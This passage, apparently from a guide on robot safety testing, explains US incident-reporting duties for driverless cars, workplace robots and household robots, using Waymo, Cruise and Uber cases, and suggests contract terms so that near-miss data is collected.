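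Engineers can also misjudge which encounters a change affects. Waymo's August release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, but it made them worse at waiting for school buses. To check an estimate of $q$, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and compare the movements. If the packing arm moves differently in encounters outside the expected 4%, the change has affected more than the engineers thought, and the tester has to discard more of the old evidence.

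### What nobody has to report

The loop depends on incidents reaching someone who can act on them. The duties differ greatly between kinds of robot. For the United States, the main ones are:

| Robot | What has to be reported | What can go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Crashes above certain thresholds, to NHTSA | Near misses and illegal manoeuvres without a crash |
| Workplace robot | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, to OSHA | Lesser injuries, dropped loads, emergency stops |
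| Household robot | Product defects that could create a substantial hazard, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Accidents that owners never mention to the manufacturer |

The rules for cars get crash information to regulators quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the report required by the agency's order five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation. NHTSA had earlier investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians because of two crash reports filed under the same order and two public reports of cars moving towards people in crosswalks.

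Authorities received far less information before Uber's fatal crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, most of them minor. Arizona had not collected any information from self-driving car companies to monitor their safety.

Companies that are required to report a failure may still describe it unclearly. The law firm's investigation released by Cruise (2024) found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, as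 Smith (2024) points out. By then, California had suspended the company's permit for driverless cars.

Reports about workplace robots seldom contain what a tester needs. An employer has to report an amputation within 24 hours, but doesn't have to give the robot's software version, the number of similar robots in use or the hours that people spent near them. Manufacturers don't have to publish the safety data that the new EU machinery law requires them to keep. For household robots, the manufacturer may be the only one who knows even the number of hours in use.

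If the packing arm drops a 5-kilogram load into an empty aisle, neither the warehouse nor the arm's manufacturer normally has to tell anyone. Another warehouse with the same arm may learn about the fault only when a load hits someone. A buyer can reduce this risk with a purchase contract that requires the manufacturer to collect reports of dropped loads and emergency stops from all its customers, record the software version for each, and send every customer the resulting scenarios.
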